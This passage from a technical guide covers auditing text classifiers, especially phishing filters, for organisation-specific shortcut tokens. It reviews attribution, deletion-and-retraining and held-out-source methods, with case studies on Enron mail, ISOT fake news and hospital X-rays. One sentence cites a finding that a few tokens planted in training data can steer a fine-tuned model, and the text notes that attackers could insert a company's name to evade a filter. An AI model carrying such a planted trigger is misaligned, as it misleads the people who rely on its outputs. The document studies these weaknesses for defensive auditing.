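| Restaurants and other businesses (Yelp) | 18% | 30% | 56% |
| Kitchen products (Amazon) | 78% | 100% | 100% |

The kitchen results are the most relevant to company names, because the confirmed shortcuts include the brands Cuisinart, Pyrex, Breville and Oxo. Using integrated gradients instead of attention gave similar results on the film and Yelp reviews (34% and 60% after all three steps), so the choice of score seems to matter little here. These percentages don't measure how many shortcuts the method missed, but a separate test on biographies of surgeons and physicians gives some idea. In that test, the top 50 tokens included 9 of 12 gendered words that another team had listed as improper evidence.

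For an email audit, the main weakness is the choice of the second dataset. Many phishing datasets take their safe mail from Enron, so a careless auditor could compare two of them. "Enron" would then matter in both and look like a genuine signal. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) raises the more general objection that the method only works if the pattern is absent from at least one dataset. The synonym step also needs adapting, since a company's name has no synonyms. An auditor could swap in other companies' names instead.

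A difference in importance is also fairly weak evidence by itself that a token is organisation-specific. Cao, Metzger and Zafarani (2026), in *Fake News Theories*, ranked features such as vagueness and supporting evidence by importance in two news datasets, and the rankings had a correlation of only 0.17. The features came from theories of persuasion and credibility, so even a feature with a sound rationale can vary in importance between datasets.

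### Changes in a word's neighbours

Chew, Lin and colleagues (*Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Text Classification with Neighborhood Analysis*, 2023) look for evidence inside the model. Developers usually take a language model already trained on general text and fine-tune it by training it further on their own labelled examples. Fine-tuning changes the tokens' embeddings and can move a spurious token's embedding close to those of words that really indicate the class.

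In RoBERTa, a model similar to BERT, the nearest neighbours of "spielberg" were originally other surnames, such as "goldberg". After fine-tuning on film reviews, they included "exquisite" and "remarkable". The neighbours of "Canada" changed from other countries to insults after training on a toxic-comment dataset in which 94% of the comments mentioning Canada were toxic.

The researchers measure the change with a spurious score:

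score = (1/K) Σ |f(bᵢ) − f(aᵢ)|

Here bᵢ and aᵢ are the token's i-th nearest neighbours before and after fine-tuning, f is a classifier's predicted probability of the positive or toxic class, and K is 100. In a controlled test, removing every positive review containing "movie" from a set of Amazon reviews raised the score for "movie" from 0.09 to 67.4, apparently in percentage points, while the score for "film" stayed at 0.03.

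Annotators confirmed 53% of the top 50 tokens for film reviews and 40% to 43% on two other datasets. Wang and colleagues' method reached 32% on the film reviews. Chew and colleagues' method doesn't need a second dataset or labelled words, but it does need the pretrained model from before fine-tuning, so an auditor can't use it on a logistic regression or a random forest. Chew and colleagues used RoBERTa's vocabulary of 50,265 word pieces. A scan of that vocabulary could miss a company name that RoBERTa splits into several pieces, unless the auditor adds the name by hand.

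### Patterns proposed by a language model

*UNMASK* is a newer method that can find patterns as well as single tokens. A large language model reads unlabelled training examples and proposes surface patterns that shouldn't matter for the task. It writes each one as a short piece of code that returns true or false for any text. A pattern could be a name, a signature format or a legal notice, so the method might be useful for detecting house style.

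The software then counts how often each pattern occurs in each class and applies Fisher's exact test, which gives the probability of an association at least that strong arising by chance. It corrects for the large number of tests and keeps only patterns that pass the test again on held-out data. Ravuru and Srivastava next check whether the trained classifier uses each remaining pattern. One language model edits examples to remove the pattern without changing their meaning, and another checks the edits. The pattern counts as exploited if removing it significantly lowers the predicted probability of the associated class.

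The test used a dataset where the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. BERT relied on nine of the ten patterns and RoBERTa on six, although both had trained on the same data. Counts alone therefore can't show what a particular model has learned.

However, the statistical tests don't separate spurious patterns from genuine ones. In a phishing filter, "click" would pass all of them even though it is a genuine sign of phishing. Telling the two apart depends mainly on the language model that proposes the patterns, and the researchers did not test it on company names.

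| Method | What the auditor needs | Main weakness in an email audit |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and Culotta | About 110 to 260 labelled words, or labels from a similar task | Fails if the source determines the label |
| Wang and colleagues | A second dataset for the same task | Misses a company that is in both datasets |
| Chew and colleagues | The original pretrained model | Doesn't work for linear or tree models |
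| Ravuru and Srivastava | Language models to propose patterns and edit examples | A language model decides what is irrelevant |

### When an organisation's name is legitimate evidence

All four methods test whether a word is relevant to the task, without accounting for where the model will run. Stringhini and Thonnard used company-specific words on purpose in IdentityMailer, a system that checks outgoing mail for messages sent by someone who has taken over an employee's account. It learns each employee's habits and requests proof of identity if an email doesn't fit them.

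The researchers built the system on Enron's archive and hand-picked 46 words from the archive's most common business vocabulary, including "gas", "trader" and "Enron". They also gave the system 22,849 email addresses that staff had written to and 595 web domains that they had linked to. In a phishing filter for general use, nearly all of these would be organisation-specific signals.

Organisation-specific tokens such as "Enron" are legitimate features here for two reasons. First, the system runs inside the company that supplied the data, and another company would choose its own words. Second, the company's name does not identify the class by itself. The system learns one employee's habits by comparing that person's emails with a sample written mostly by colleagues, so "Enron" occurs in both classes and helps only if the employee uses it unusually often or rarely.

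In cross-validation, for employees who had sent 1,000 emails, the system flagged about 90% of emails written by other people and one in 12 of the employees' own. For employees who had sent 8,000, it flagged 96% of emails written by other people and one in 58 of their own.

In a second test, the researchers took real attack emails that other companies had received, changed only the sender's address, and again caught about 90% for employees with at least 1,000 sent emails. This result is harder to interpret because those emails differed from Enron's in source as well as intent, so the company-specific features may have made them easier to catch. To imitate a more careful attacker, the researchers then altered the spearphishing emails to copy an employee's usual sending time, favourite contact and 20 most common words. The system still caught about 82% for an employee with 1,000 sent emails,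 so unfamiliar vocabulary was probably not the main reason for its success.

The fake-news study by Cao and colleagues is a less clear case. They trained XGBoost, a gradient boosting program, on features based on social science theories. One was "source credibility", the idea that people judge a claim partly by who makes it. It accounted for 97.2% of the model's feature importance on GossipCop, a collection of celebrity news, and 45.8% on ReCOVery, a collection of articles about COVID-19.

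The researchers encoded the credibility feature as the publisher's identity, with a separate yes-or-no input for each publisher, although its name suggests a measure of reputation. The model learned from the labels which publishers were associated with fake news. The researchers warn that publishers may be strongly associated with labels in some of these datasets, and that the result doesn't show that credibility is the strongest sign of misinformation in general.

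Whether this is knowledge or a shortcut depends on how the classifier is used. A publisher's record is a reasonable guide for a service that monitors a fixed list of news sites, and careful readers use it too. But the encoding gives the model no information about sites outside the training data. It would also be little help in spotting a false story from a normally reliable publisher, which may be when readers most need a warning.

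The meaning of a high score also depends on how the articles were labelled. If each article takes its publisher's rating, as in the NELA-GT-2019 news collection, a high score shows only that the model has recovered the rating list. If fact-checkers judged each article separately, the same score would be evidence that some publishers print more false stories than others.

An auditor should also consider how easily someone could fake the signal. Anyone can type "Enron" in an email, but faking a sender's domain is harder if the mail server checks it with SPF or DKIM, two standard ways of verifying where an email came from. A filter at company A could reasonably give some weight to a verified company address while ignoring the company's name in the text. A verified address doesn't prove an email is safe, though, because an attacker who controls an employee's account will pass both checks.

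### What to record for each token

A written record lets someone else check the decision and shows which tokens to test together. The entries below continue the invented example, for a filter that another company plans to use.

| Entry | "enron" | "meeting" |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring method and rank | Coefficients, 1st on the safe side | Coefficients, 7th on the safe side |
| Emails with the token (Enron / archive / university safe / university phishing) | 2,400 / 6 / 2 / 2 | 1,000 / 60 / 80 / 40 |
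| Odds ratio in the whole corpus | 461 | 10.7 |
| Odds ratio within the university, with 95% interval | 1.0 (0.1–7.1) | 2.1 (1.4–3.1) |
| Meaning in the sampled emails | Company name, mostly in signatures | Appointments between colleagues |
| Tokens that often occur with it | "houston", staff names | "schedule", "attach" |
| Expected in the new company's safe mail | Almost never | Often |
| Could an attacker add it? | Yes, easily | Yes, and likely in spearphishing |
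| Decision | Organisation-specific and spurious | Undecided, partly a sign of the source |
| Next test | Remove together with the other Enron names | Remove separately |

Ideally, two people should make each decision independently. Wang and Culotta's annotators agreed on 96% of words, but most reviews can be understood without knowledge of a particular company, so agreement on email tokens may be lower. The auditor should also make and date each decision before running any deletion test. Otherwise, the auditor may be tempted to reclassify a token as genuine because removing it lowered the accuracy.

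## Removing the suspect tokens and retraining: the Reuters articles

Once the auditor has a list of suspect tokens, the next step is to test them by changing the text. Masking removes a token from the test emails without changing the trained model, which shows whether this model uses the token. Swapping replaces the token with another, or inserts it where it was absent, which shows whether the token changes the model's decisions. Deletion with retraining also removes the token from the training emails, which shows whether a model can still predict the label without it.

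These tests can produce opposite results for the same token. Suppose every safe email contains company A's name and the phrase "registered office", and no phishing email contains either. The name appears several times in each safe email, so the trained filter gives it most of the weight. The log-odds of phishing are +3 for an email with neither, and the name subtracts 5 and the phrase subtracts 1. Safe emails score −3 and phishing emails score +3, so the filter classifies every email correctly.

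- If the auditor masks the name in the test emails, every safe email scores +2 and the filter flags it. Accuracy falls to 50%.
- If the auditor inserts the name into the phishing emails, they score −2 and all of them pass as safe.
- If the auditor deletes the name everywhere and retrains, the weight moves to the phrase and accuracy returns to 100%.

Adding the name gets any of these phishing emails through the original filter, but an auditor who ran only the last test might decide that the name doesn't matter.

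| Test | What the auditor changes | What a large effect shows | What a small effect can hide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masking | Test emails | The model uses the token, or the gap confuses it | Another token that does the same job |
| Swapping or inserting | Test emails | The token can change decisions | Other tokens from the same organisation |
| Deletion with retraining | Training and test emails | The remaining tokens can't fully replace it | Heavy reliance on the token in the original model |

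### Masking without misleading the model

*Gender Bias in Explainability* (2025) describes two scores that researchers often use to measure the effect of masking. Comprehensiveness is how far the model's output falls when they remove the highest-scoring tokens. Sufficiency is how far it falls when they keep only those tokens. Suppose a filter gives an Enron memo a 95% probability of being safe. If that falls to 60% without "enron", "vince" and "houston", their comprehensiveness is 0.35. If the three words alone still get 90%, their sufficiency is 0.05, so they are almost enough to produce the same prediction.

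As with shuffled features, part of the fall in accuracy may come from text unlike anything the model saw in training. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) measured this effect on photographs. The network was right 76.68% of the time on ordinary pictures. When the researchers replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each picture with a constant value, accuracy fell to 0.5%. New networks trained on pictures altered in the same way reached 63.53%. So about 63 of the 76 points lost came from the unfamiliar look of the pictures, and about 13 from the missing information.

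Removing one name from an email is a much milder change, and a filter that counts words was usually trained on plenty of emails without that name. A network that processes words in order is more likely to make errors because the sentence is broken. The auditor can check for this effect by masking the same number of randomly chosen words in the same emails. If accuracy falls by ten points when the name is masked and by eight when random words are masked, most of the loss isn't specific to the name.

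Another remedy is to train the model on texts with some words missing. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (2021) found that this made models much more robust to masked text. But it produces a different model, so it is more useful to a developer planning a future audit than to someone auditing a filter already in use.

### Swapping words: the media-bias study

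Wessel and Horych (2024), in *Beyond the Surface*, combined an attribution method with purpose-built tests to study a RoBERTa model that classifies news sentences as biased or unbiased according to their wording. Names were suspect because an existing model for this task classified the words "Donald Trump" alone as biased (with 53% confidence) and "Hillary Clinton" as unbiased (with 81%).

The researchers first ran LIME on the sentences that experts had labelled as biased. They kept the five highest scores in each sentence and averaged them by word, which produced a list of 4,237 tokens. Emotionally charged words such as "Bizarrely", "Lefty" and "heartlessness" ranked highest, but each occurred only once in the data. The ranking is weak evidence because of these single occurrences and because LIME used only 100 altered copies of each sentence. Wessel and Horych call the result only suggestive.

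They next removed people's names and other named entities from a test set. This lowered the F1 score from 0.82 to 0.79, so the model relied on them only slightly. For the swapping test, they wrote template sentences whose bias didn't depend on the group mentioned, then filled in the group with different words. This gave 1,900 sentences, half of them biased. A model that ignored the inserted word would score the same for every group.

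| Words inserted | F1 by group |
|---|---|
| Gender | Female 0.75, non-binary 0.69, male 0.68 |
| Religion | Christianity 0.89, Islam 0.89, atheism 0.80 |
| Politicians' names | Conservatives 0.97, liberals 0.91, socialists 0.89 |

The scores differ, so the inserted words affected the model's decisions. But each category had only four templates, and a group's F1 doesn't show how many individual decisions changed.

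In a further test, the researchers put the same statements in quotation marks and attributed them to someone else, which they counted as unbiased reporting. The model recognised 82% of the biased statements when they stood alone, but correctly classified only 48% of the quoted versions as unbiased. Quotation reduced the share it called biased from 82% to 52%, so it changed some decisions, though far fewer than it should have. Wessel and Horych's conclusion that the model can't tell the difference is therefore slightly too strong.

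An auditor can adapt the method by replacing company A's name in safe emails with other companies' names and counting the verdicts that change. Several replacement names are better than one, because any single name may have associations of its own. For the reverse test, the auditor can insert company A's name into phishing emails and use Adebayo and colleagues' spurious score. Newer language models should be tested the same way, because *LoRA Users Beware* (Mateos Salles, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) found that a few tokens planted in the training data can steer a fine-tuned model's predictions.

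### Deleting a token properly

Deleting the suspect tokens and retraining avoids the problem of unfamiliar text but creates others. The most basic is deciding what to put in place of the deleted tokens. Suppose an auditor replaces every "Reuters" in a news corpus with "AGENCY". If only the real articles mentioned Reuters, only they will contain "AGENCY", and the retrained model will use the placeholder as the old one used the name.

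*A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) analysed this leak for images. In its example, a classifier must predict whether an object is on the left or the right of a picture. Blanking out the object leaves a blank patch on the same side, so a retrained classifier can still classify every picture correctly. The paper's remedy is to fill the gap with plausible pixels, which makes it hard to detect where anything is missing. With text, the auditor can delete the token along with anything that only made sense beside it. Deleting just the name from "WASHINGTON (Reuters) -" leaves empty brackets, and a model that processes punctuation could use them to identify a Reuters article just as well.

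Redundant words are the other main problem. *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP* (Madsen, Meade and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a film review that reads "The movie is great. I really liked it." A model may rely on "great" and ignore "liked", so "liked" gets a low importance score. When "great" is deleted, the retrained model learns from "liked" and performs as well as before. Someone who saw only that result might conclude that "great" was never important.

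Their solution is to score the words again after each round:

1. Score the tokens and mask the highest-scoring 10%.
2. Retrain the model on the masked text.
3. Score the remaining tokens with the new model and mask the next 10%.
4. Repeat, and compare each result with the result of masking the same number of random tokens.

The second round should catch "liked", because the new model relies on it. On one set of long medical records with many redundancies, Madsen and colleagues could confirm that gradient scores identified important words only when they re-scored the words after every round. In an email audit, the same procedure might reveal staff names and office addresses that moved up the ranking only after the company's name was removed. Each round requires at least one training run, and preferably several to average out random variation. Hooker and colleagues trained five networks for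 each setting for this reason.

### The Reuters articles

Verma's audit applies deletion with retraining to the ISOT fake-news corpus, a widely used collection of 21,417 real articles, all from Reuters, and 23,481 fake ones from sites that fact-checkers had flagged. The audit is a single-author preprint, so its findings deserve some caution, although Verma has released the code. The name "Reuters" appears in 99.21% of the real articles and 0.04% of the fake ones. One of the paper's tables gives the counted form as "(Reuters)", so the name without brackets may appear in more of the fake articles.

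A rule that labels articles containing "(Reuters)" as real and all others as fake would misclassify about 169 real articles and 9 fake ones, giving 99.6% accuracy and an F1 of 0.996. A logistic regression trained on the full text of the articles did slightly worse, reaching 0.9935.

Verma then removed the suspect tokens and retrained. To remove the name "Reuters", the program deleted the whole opening dateline, including the city, and every later mention of the agency. The table gives F1 for the logistic regression on a random test split, with fake as the positive class.

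| Input to the model | F1 |
|---|---|
| Subject field only, with no article text | 1.0000 |
| Headline and article, nothing removed | 0.9935 |
| Reuters name and datelines removed | 0.9886 |
| Duplicate articles removed | 0.9865 |
| Name, datelines and duplicates removed | 0.9814 |
| As above, without the 10 highest-weight words | 0.9758 |
| As above, without the 100 highest-weight words | 0.9600 |
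| As above, without the 500 highest-weight words | 0.9383 |
| As above, without the 1,000 highest-weight words | 0.9263 |

Removing the name lowered the score by only 0.49 points. A small drop near the top of the scale can mean a fair number of new mistakes, and here the gap to a perfect score grew by about three quarters, from 0.65 to 1.14 points. The model trained without the name was still almost always right. Removing duplicates lowered the score more, by 0.70 points, because 19.37% of the test articles had also appeared word for word in the training set.

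The classifier still had an F1 of 0.9263 after another 1,000 words were deleted. Labelling every article fake would give about 0.63. The first words deleted included "said", "video", "washington", "image", "featured" and several weekdays. News agencies attribute statements with "said" and report which day something happened, while websites caption their pictures "featured image". An auditor searching for the names of organisations would suspect few of these words.

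Verma appears to have ranked the words once, before deleting any. Re-scoring the words after each round of deletions, as Madsen and colleagues recommend, would remove those that became important only after others were gone, and would probably lower the score further. The score of 0.9263 therefore shows only how much the first 1,000 words mattered to a retrained model.

A model can get a perfect score from the subject field without using the article, because real articles are labelled "politicsNews" or "worldnews" and fake ones have one of six other labels. This problem is separate from the suspect tokens, and an audit that ranks only the words of the text would never find it. In an email corpus, the equivalent might be a folder name or a header that only one source uses.

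In an earlier study, *FakeSwarm*, Wu and Ye (2023) noticed that ISOT articles beginning with "Reuters" were always real, and removed the source information before training. But they overlooked the subject field, stating that subjects don't help tell the classes apart even though their own description lists different subjects for each class. This mistake didn't affect their scores because their system used only the body text. Its F1 and accuracy were both above 97%, which agrees with Verma's finding that the Reuters name is not needed for a high score on this corpus.

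### Why removing the name cost so little

The original model, trained on the uncleaned text, very probably gave "Reuters" a large weight, because a rule based on the name is right 99.6% of the time. Verma doesn't report checking this by masking the name in that model's inputs or inserting it into fake articles. Deleting the name and retraining measures how much the name adds to everything that remains, rather than how much the original model relied on it.

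Information theory makes the distinction precise. Write t for the name, R for the rest of the text and y for the label. Then

I(t, R; y) = I(R; y) + I(t; y | R).

The left side is the information about the label in the whole text. The last term is what the name adds for a model that already has the rest, and deleting the name and retraining is sensitive only to that term. Based on the published percentages, the presence of "(Reuters)" alone provides about 0.96 of the possible 1.00 bits of information about the label. But if the rest of the text also provides almost all of that information, the last term must be close to zero.

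The classifier can still identify Reuters articles from the rest of the text because every real article shares the Reuters house style. As an invented example, suppose that a style consists of 101 small, independent habits, each of which occurs in 60% of Reuters articles and 40% of other articles. Guessing the source from one habit is right 60% of the time, while a majority vote of all 101 is right about 98% of the time. Deleting ten habits lowers that to about 97%, and deleting 50 to about 93%. Real writing habits overlap, so a real classifier would need more of them to reach the same accuracy, but the slow decline resembles the one in Verma's table.

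Verma's logistic regression also needed few examples to learn these habits. Trained on 543 articles, 2% of the training set, it reached an F1 of 0.9334. Judging whether a news story is true normally requires evidence from outside the text, so such a high score from so few examples suggests that the model is recognising writing style.

Correlated tokens share importance, which makes their individual scores hard to interpret. The problem is worse here because thousands of tokens can substitute for the ones removed. Deleting "Reuters" or "enron" is still worth doing because it removes an easy way for an attacker to fool the filter, but the retrained model may still recognise the organisation from the remaining tokens.

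### Moving to new topics

To find out whether the remaining signal was useful elsewhere, Verma trained on some subjects and tested on others. The training set had Reuters articles on politics and fake articles from three subject groups. The test set had Reuters world news and fake articles from the other three groups. Verma also trained on earlier articles and tested on later ones. All of these runs used data with the name, datelines and duplicates already removed.

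The table compares the best linear model with DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT.

| Test articles | Model | F1 | AUC | Average precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random split | Linear | 0.9905 | 0.9995 | 0.9995 |
| Random split | DistilBERT | 0.9993 | 1.0000 | 1.0000 |
| Later dates | Linear | 0.9774 | 0.9993 | 0.9964 |
| Later dates | DistilBERT | 0.9922 | 1.0000 | 0.9999 |
| New topics | Linear | 0.8067 | 0.9872 | 0.9475 |
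| New topics | DistilBERT | 0.2592 | 0.9654 | 0.8711 |

Testing on later articles made little difference, since both classes still came from the same kinds of source. On new topics, the linear model lost 5.2 points of average precision and DistilBERT lost 12.9. DistilBERT also flagged about 77% of the real articles as fake. Verma retrained it from different random starting points, for five runs in all, and even the best run had a lower average precision than the linear model (0.9232).

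DistilBERT's F1 on held-out articles from the training topics was 0.9995, so it looked like the better choice, and a developer following normal practice would have had no warning of the shortcut. Verma concludes that a more powerful model learns the shortcut more precisely instead of avoiding it. The results fit this conclusion, but they come from one small transformer trained with one set of settings, so they don't establish a general rule about larger models.

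### Separating lost skill from changed class proportions

F1 fell partly because the models did worse on the new topics and partly because the proportion of fake articles fell from 46.1% in the random test set to 11.9% in the new one. F1 depends on that proportion even if the model is equally good at telling the classes apart.

Williams (2020), in *The Effect of Class Imbalance on Precision-Recall Curves*, gives the formulas. Let T be the share of fake articles that the model catches (its recall), F the share of real articles that it wrongly flags, and r the number of fake articles divided by the number of real ones. Then

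precision = T / (T + F/r)

F1 = 2T / (T + F/r + 1).

A smaller r makes F/r larger, so precision and F1 both fall while T and F stay the same.

The published results are enough to work out both rates for the linear model. It caught 98.8% of fake articles and wrongly flagged 0.57% of real ones on the random split, compared with 95.0% and about 5.5% on new topics. Putting each pair of rates into the F1 formula with each class proportion gives four values.

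| Error rates | 46.1% fake | 11.9% fake |
|---|---|---|
| From the random split | 0.990 | 0.973 |
| From the new topics | 0.943 | 0.807 |

Verma observed only the top left and bottom right values. The bottom left value agrees with a separate check, in which Verma discarded real articles at random until the proportions matched and got 0.9427. Matching the proportions recovers most of the loss, so Verma attributes most of it to the class proportions and a badly placed threshold.

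The table suggests instead that most of the drop appears only when the class proportions and the error rates both change. The change in proportions alone lowers the score by 1.7 points and the worse error rates alone lower it by 4.8, but together they lower it by 18.4. This is because wrongly flagging 5.5% of real articles does limited harm when the classes are about equal, but a lot when there are seven real articles for every fake one. A filter in use would face both problems at once, because phishing is usually a small share of a company's mail.

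Part of the loss comes from the threshold. The best possible threshold for the new topics would have raised the linear model's F1 from 0.807 to 0.889, and DistilBERT's from 0.26 to 0.80. Finding that threshold requires labelled articles on the new topics, which a developer may not have.

Average precision depends on class proportions, and Verma is wrong to treat it as unaffected by them. In an example from *Model validation in machine learning* (2026), a classifier has an AUC of 0.934 on two datasets, but its average precision is 0.918 when half the cases are positive and 0.463 when 5% are. The drop from 0.9995 to 0.9475 therefore overstates the loss that a like-for-like comparison would show.

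AUC is the better measure here because it doesn't depend on the proportions of real and fake articles. For the linear model it fell from 0.9995 to 0.9872, so the chance of the model rating a random real article as more likely to be fake than a random fake one rose from about 0.05% to 1.3%. DistilBERT's AUC fell further, from 1.0000 to 0.9654. Both models did get worse at telling the classes apart, though they still ranked most articles correctly.

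### What the new topics and LIAR leave open

All the real articles in the test set are still from Reuters, so a model that had learned to recognise Reuters' house style could still get a high AUC on new topics. The test changes both the subject matter and the mix of fake articles, so it can't isolate the effect of the organisation. The model might do much worse on real articles from another news agency.

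Verma's last test did use different sources. The models trained on the whole ISOT corpus and then classified 1,267 statements from LIAR, a dataset of political claims that the fact-checking organisation PolitiFact had rated for truth. AUC was close to chance for all three models, at 0.54 for logistic regression, 0.56 for the other linear model and 0.57 for DistilBERT. Always answering "real" would have been right 56.35% of the time, and none of the models was more accurate.

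These models clearly can't judge political claims, but the reason is uncertain. LIAR's claims average 18 words, compared with 415 for ISOT's articles, so a model has far less text to work with. The claims are also individual statements rather than news articles, and many would never contain a photo caption or an attribution such as "officials said". Even a detector that had learned something useful about false news articles might fail on LIAR's claims.

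Length is probably not the whole explanation. When Verma trained and tested the logistic regression only on ISOT headlines, it reached an F1 of 0.9265, so a short text can be enough when the sources stay the same. But that version had learned from headlines, while the models in the LIAR test had learned mostly from long articles. Separating the effect of the organisation from those of length and genre would require testing the models on full-length articles from publishers they had never seen, including real articles from an agency other than Reuters.

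## Testing on organisations absent from the training data

A held-out-source test, unlike Verma's new-topic test, leaves one source out of training and then tests the model only on that source. It gives a developer the best indication available from existing data of how a filter will behave at a new company.

### Running the test

1. Remove duplicates across the whole collection, after cleaning the text. The same spam campaign can reach several archives, and a copy left in the training data would make the held-out source partly familiar.
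2. Set one source aside. Build the vocabulary, rank the features, choose the suspect ones and set the threshold using only the other sources.
3. Train one model with the suspect features and one without, and score both on the source set aside.
4. Repeat from step 2 for each of the other sources.
5. For each source, report the AUC, and separately the accuracy, recall and false-alarm rate at the threshold from step 2.

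Choosing the features again for each held-out organisation is tedious, but it matches real use, where the people building the filter haven't seen the new company's mail. An auditor who drops a word because it causes errors on Enron's mail, and then reports a better score on Enron, has fitted the feature list to the test data.

AUC and accuracy need separate reporting because accuracy can fall sharply while AUC stays the same. Suppose every email from a new company scores 2 points higher in log-odds because it lacks the training company's name. The order of the emails doesn't change, so neither does the AUC. But a safe email that would have scored −1 now scores +1, and a threshold of 0 flags it. A reader who saw only the AUC would miss these false alarms. Low accuracy on its own could make the filter look useless when it only needs a new threshold.

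A source with only one class has no AUC. The auditor can report recall if the source contains only phishing, or the false-alarm rate if it contains only safe mail. Holding out one source of each kind together gives an AUC, but the model might get a high one by telling the two organisations apart.

Holding out a large source also shrinks the training set, which can itself lower the score. Removing the same number of emails at random instead shows how much of the loss comes from the smaller training set. The held-out test provides little evidence of how the classifier handles emails from attackers who mention a training company's name, because mail from other companies seldom contains it. The auditor still needs the insertion test to check this.

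### Hospitals with different rates of pneumonia

*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) reports the pneumonia study that Geirhos and colleagues recount. The study used 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a hospital network in Indiana. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of Mount Sinai's images, 1.2% of the NIH's and 1.0% of Indiana's. The table shows each model's AUC.

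| Training hospitals | Tested on NIH | Tested on Mount Sinai | Tested on both together | Tested on Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The model trained on both hospitals scored 0.931 on their pooled images but only 0.733 and 0.805 on each hospital's images separately. The pooled score is higher because it often compares a pneumonia case from Mount Sinai with an image without pneumonia from the NIH, and the model can rank such a pair correctly just by recognising the hospital.

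An auditor can calculate how far this alone would get a model. Let a be the share of positive examples that come from one source, and b the share of negative examples that come from the other. A model that ranks examples only by source, with ties counting half, has

AUC = ab + ½[a(1 − b) + (1 − a)b] = (a + b)/2.

Mount Sinai supplied 91.5% of the pneumonia cases from the two hospitals, and the NIH supplied 79.9% of the other images, so the formula gives an AUC of 0.857. Zech and colleagues got 0.861 on their test set by ranking images by hospital alone. The formula gives 1 for Kuikel and colleagues' training set, where the source determines the label.

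A held-out AUC is therefore best compared with the AUC within each training source. By that standard, the AUC of 0.815 at Indiana shows no drop in performance, although comparing it with 0.931 suggests one. It is also the highest of the three Indiana scores, but its 95% confidence interval is wide (0.745 to 0.885) because only 39 Indiana images showed pneumonia.

An experiment that controlled the link between hospital and disease provides better evidence of harm. The researchers drew five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, and kept the overall pneumonia rate at 5%.

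| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai / NIH | AUC at the training hospitals | AUC at Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

All four unbalanced sets raised the score at the training hospitals and lowered it at Indiana. The size of the loss is uncertain because the intervals for Indiana overlap, but the cause is fairly clear from the design.

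A network trained to recognise which hospital an image came from was correct for 99.95% of NIH images and 99.98% of Mount Sinai images. Covering the metal token in the corner of the image would not have prevented this, because the signal was spread over the whole image, as house style is spread over a document. On average, 36 of the 49 regions of an NIH image were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

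Another network separated Mount Sinai's inpatient wards from its emergency department without error in 6,254 images. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the hospital's archive stored the emergency images with inverted colours. The researchers noticed this only when they looked through the images. An email auditor might likewise need to hold out a single department or mail server.

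### COVID-19 X-rays

Early in the pandemic, many developers built training sets in which the source determined the label. According to *Machine learning applied on chest x-ray can aid in the diagnosis* (2021), most published papers took their X-rays of patients without COVID-19 from a set of images of children aged one to five in Guangzhou. If the COVID-19 patients are adults, a model can do well by telling adults from children.

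DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, reproduced a similar design by combining 408 COVID-19 images, mostly from scientific publications and websites, with 112,120 NIH images of other patients. Their models did well on new images from the same collections but lost half of their predictive performance on images from the Valencia region of Spain. Models trained on the Valencia images also did much worse when tested on the first set, even though the Valencia images of both classes came from the same region. Sources that seem similar can still differ enough for a model to tell them apart.

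The researchers then tested other explanations. Simpler models had the same gap, so the network's complexity didn't cause it. The gap also remained when they counted a Valencia image as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19 in it, so a difference in labelling is a less likely cause.

To find out what the models were using, the researchers swapped the small markers that label the patient's left or right side. A marker in the style of the COVID-19 images raised the predicted odds of COVID-19, and the opposite swap lowered them. Swapping random patches of the same size had significantly less effect. The drop in performance could have had many causes, and this test connects it to a particular feature.

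They also warn that a model can pass a test at a new hospital by using a shortcut that works there too. Their networks could recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam at both sets of hospitals, and patient positioning differed between the classes at both. They conclude that only a minority of the models' performance came from signs of the disease. This conclusion goes slightly beyond their evidence, because they didn't measure how much of the remaining performance depended on shared shortcuts. An email filter could pass the same way if the new company's safe mail also came from the 2000s and its phishing from recent years.

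A later study, *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (2023), checked COVID-19 datasets directly. It trained "detective" models, each to respond to one suspected shortcut, and tested whether they could separate the positive and negative images. The study found differences in sharpness and contrast in COVIDx, a dataset that computer scientists assembled, but not in three that medical professionals curated. If the detectives cannot separate the images, that rules out only the shortcuts they were trained to detect.

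### Removing word categories from a phishing filter

Hamid and colleagues tested a logistic regression on email from sources held out of training. The six sources were Enron, SpamAssassin, Ling-Spam, a 2008 collection called CEAS, Nazario and Nigerian Fraud. The model's only inputs were the shares of an email's words in each of 14 categories. The urgency category included "immediately" and "act now". The name "enron" wasn't an input, but a category could still indicate a source if one organisation used words from it unusually often.

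With all 14 categories, the model had an AUC of 0.821 on a random split. The technical discussion category had a coefficient of −38.14, and its words appeared almost only in legitimate mail. The researchers removed it and two other categories with large coefficients, sexual pleasure and promotion, because they suspected that all three reflected quirks of the datasets.

The researchers didn't apply the size rule consistently. They kept neutral formality, which had the second-largest coefficient (−29.60), as well as trust (+19.00) and greed (+18.75). They removed promotion, although it isn't among the three largest positive or three largest negative coefficients they list. They call the method rough and say that neutral formality may also reflect differences between sources.

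The smaller model had an AUC of 0.740 on the random split, a drop of about 0.08. Standardising the features accounted for 0.02 of that drop, since the unstandardised version scored 0.760. Removing the categories therefore lowered the AUC by about 0.06.

For the held-out-source test, the researchers cleaned all six files the same way and removed duplicates across them, which left 74,232 emails. The accuracies in the table are for the smaller model.

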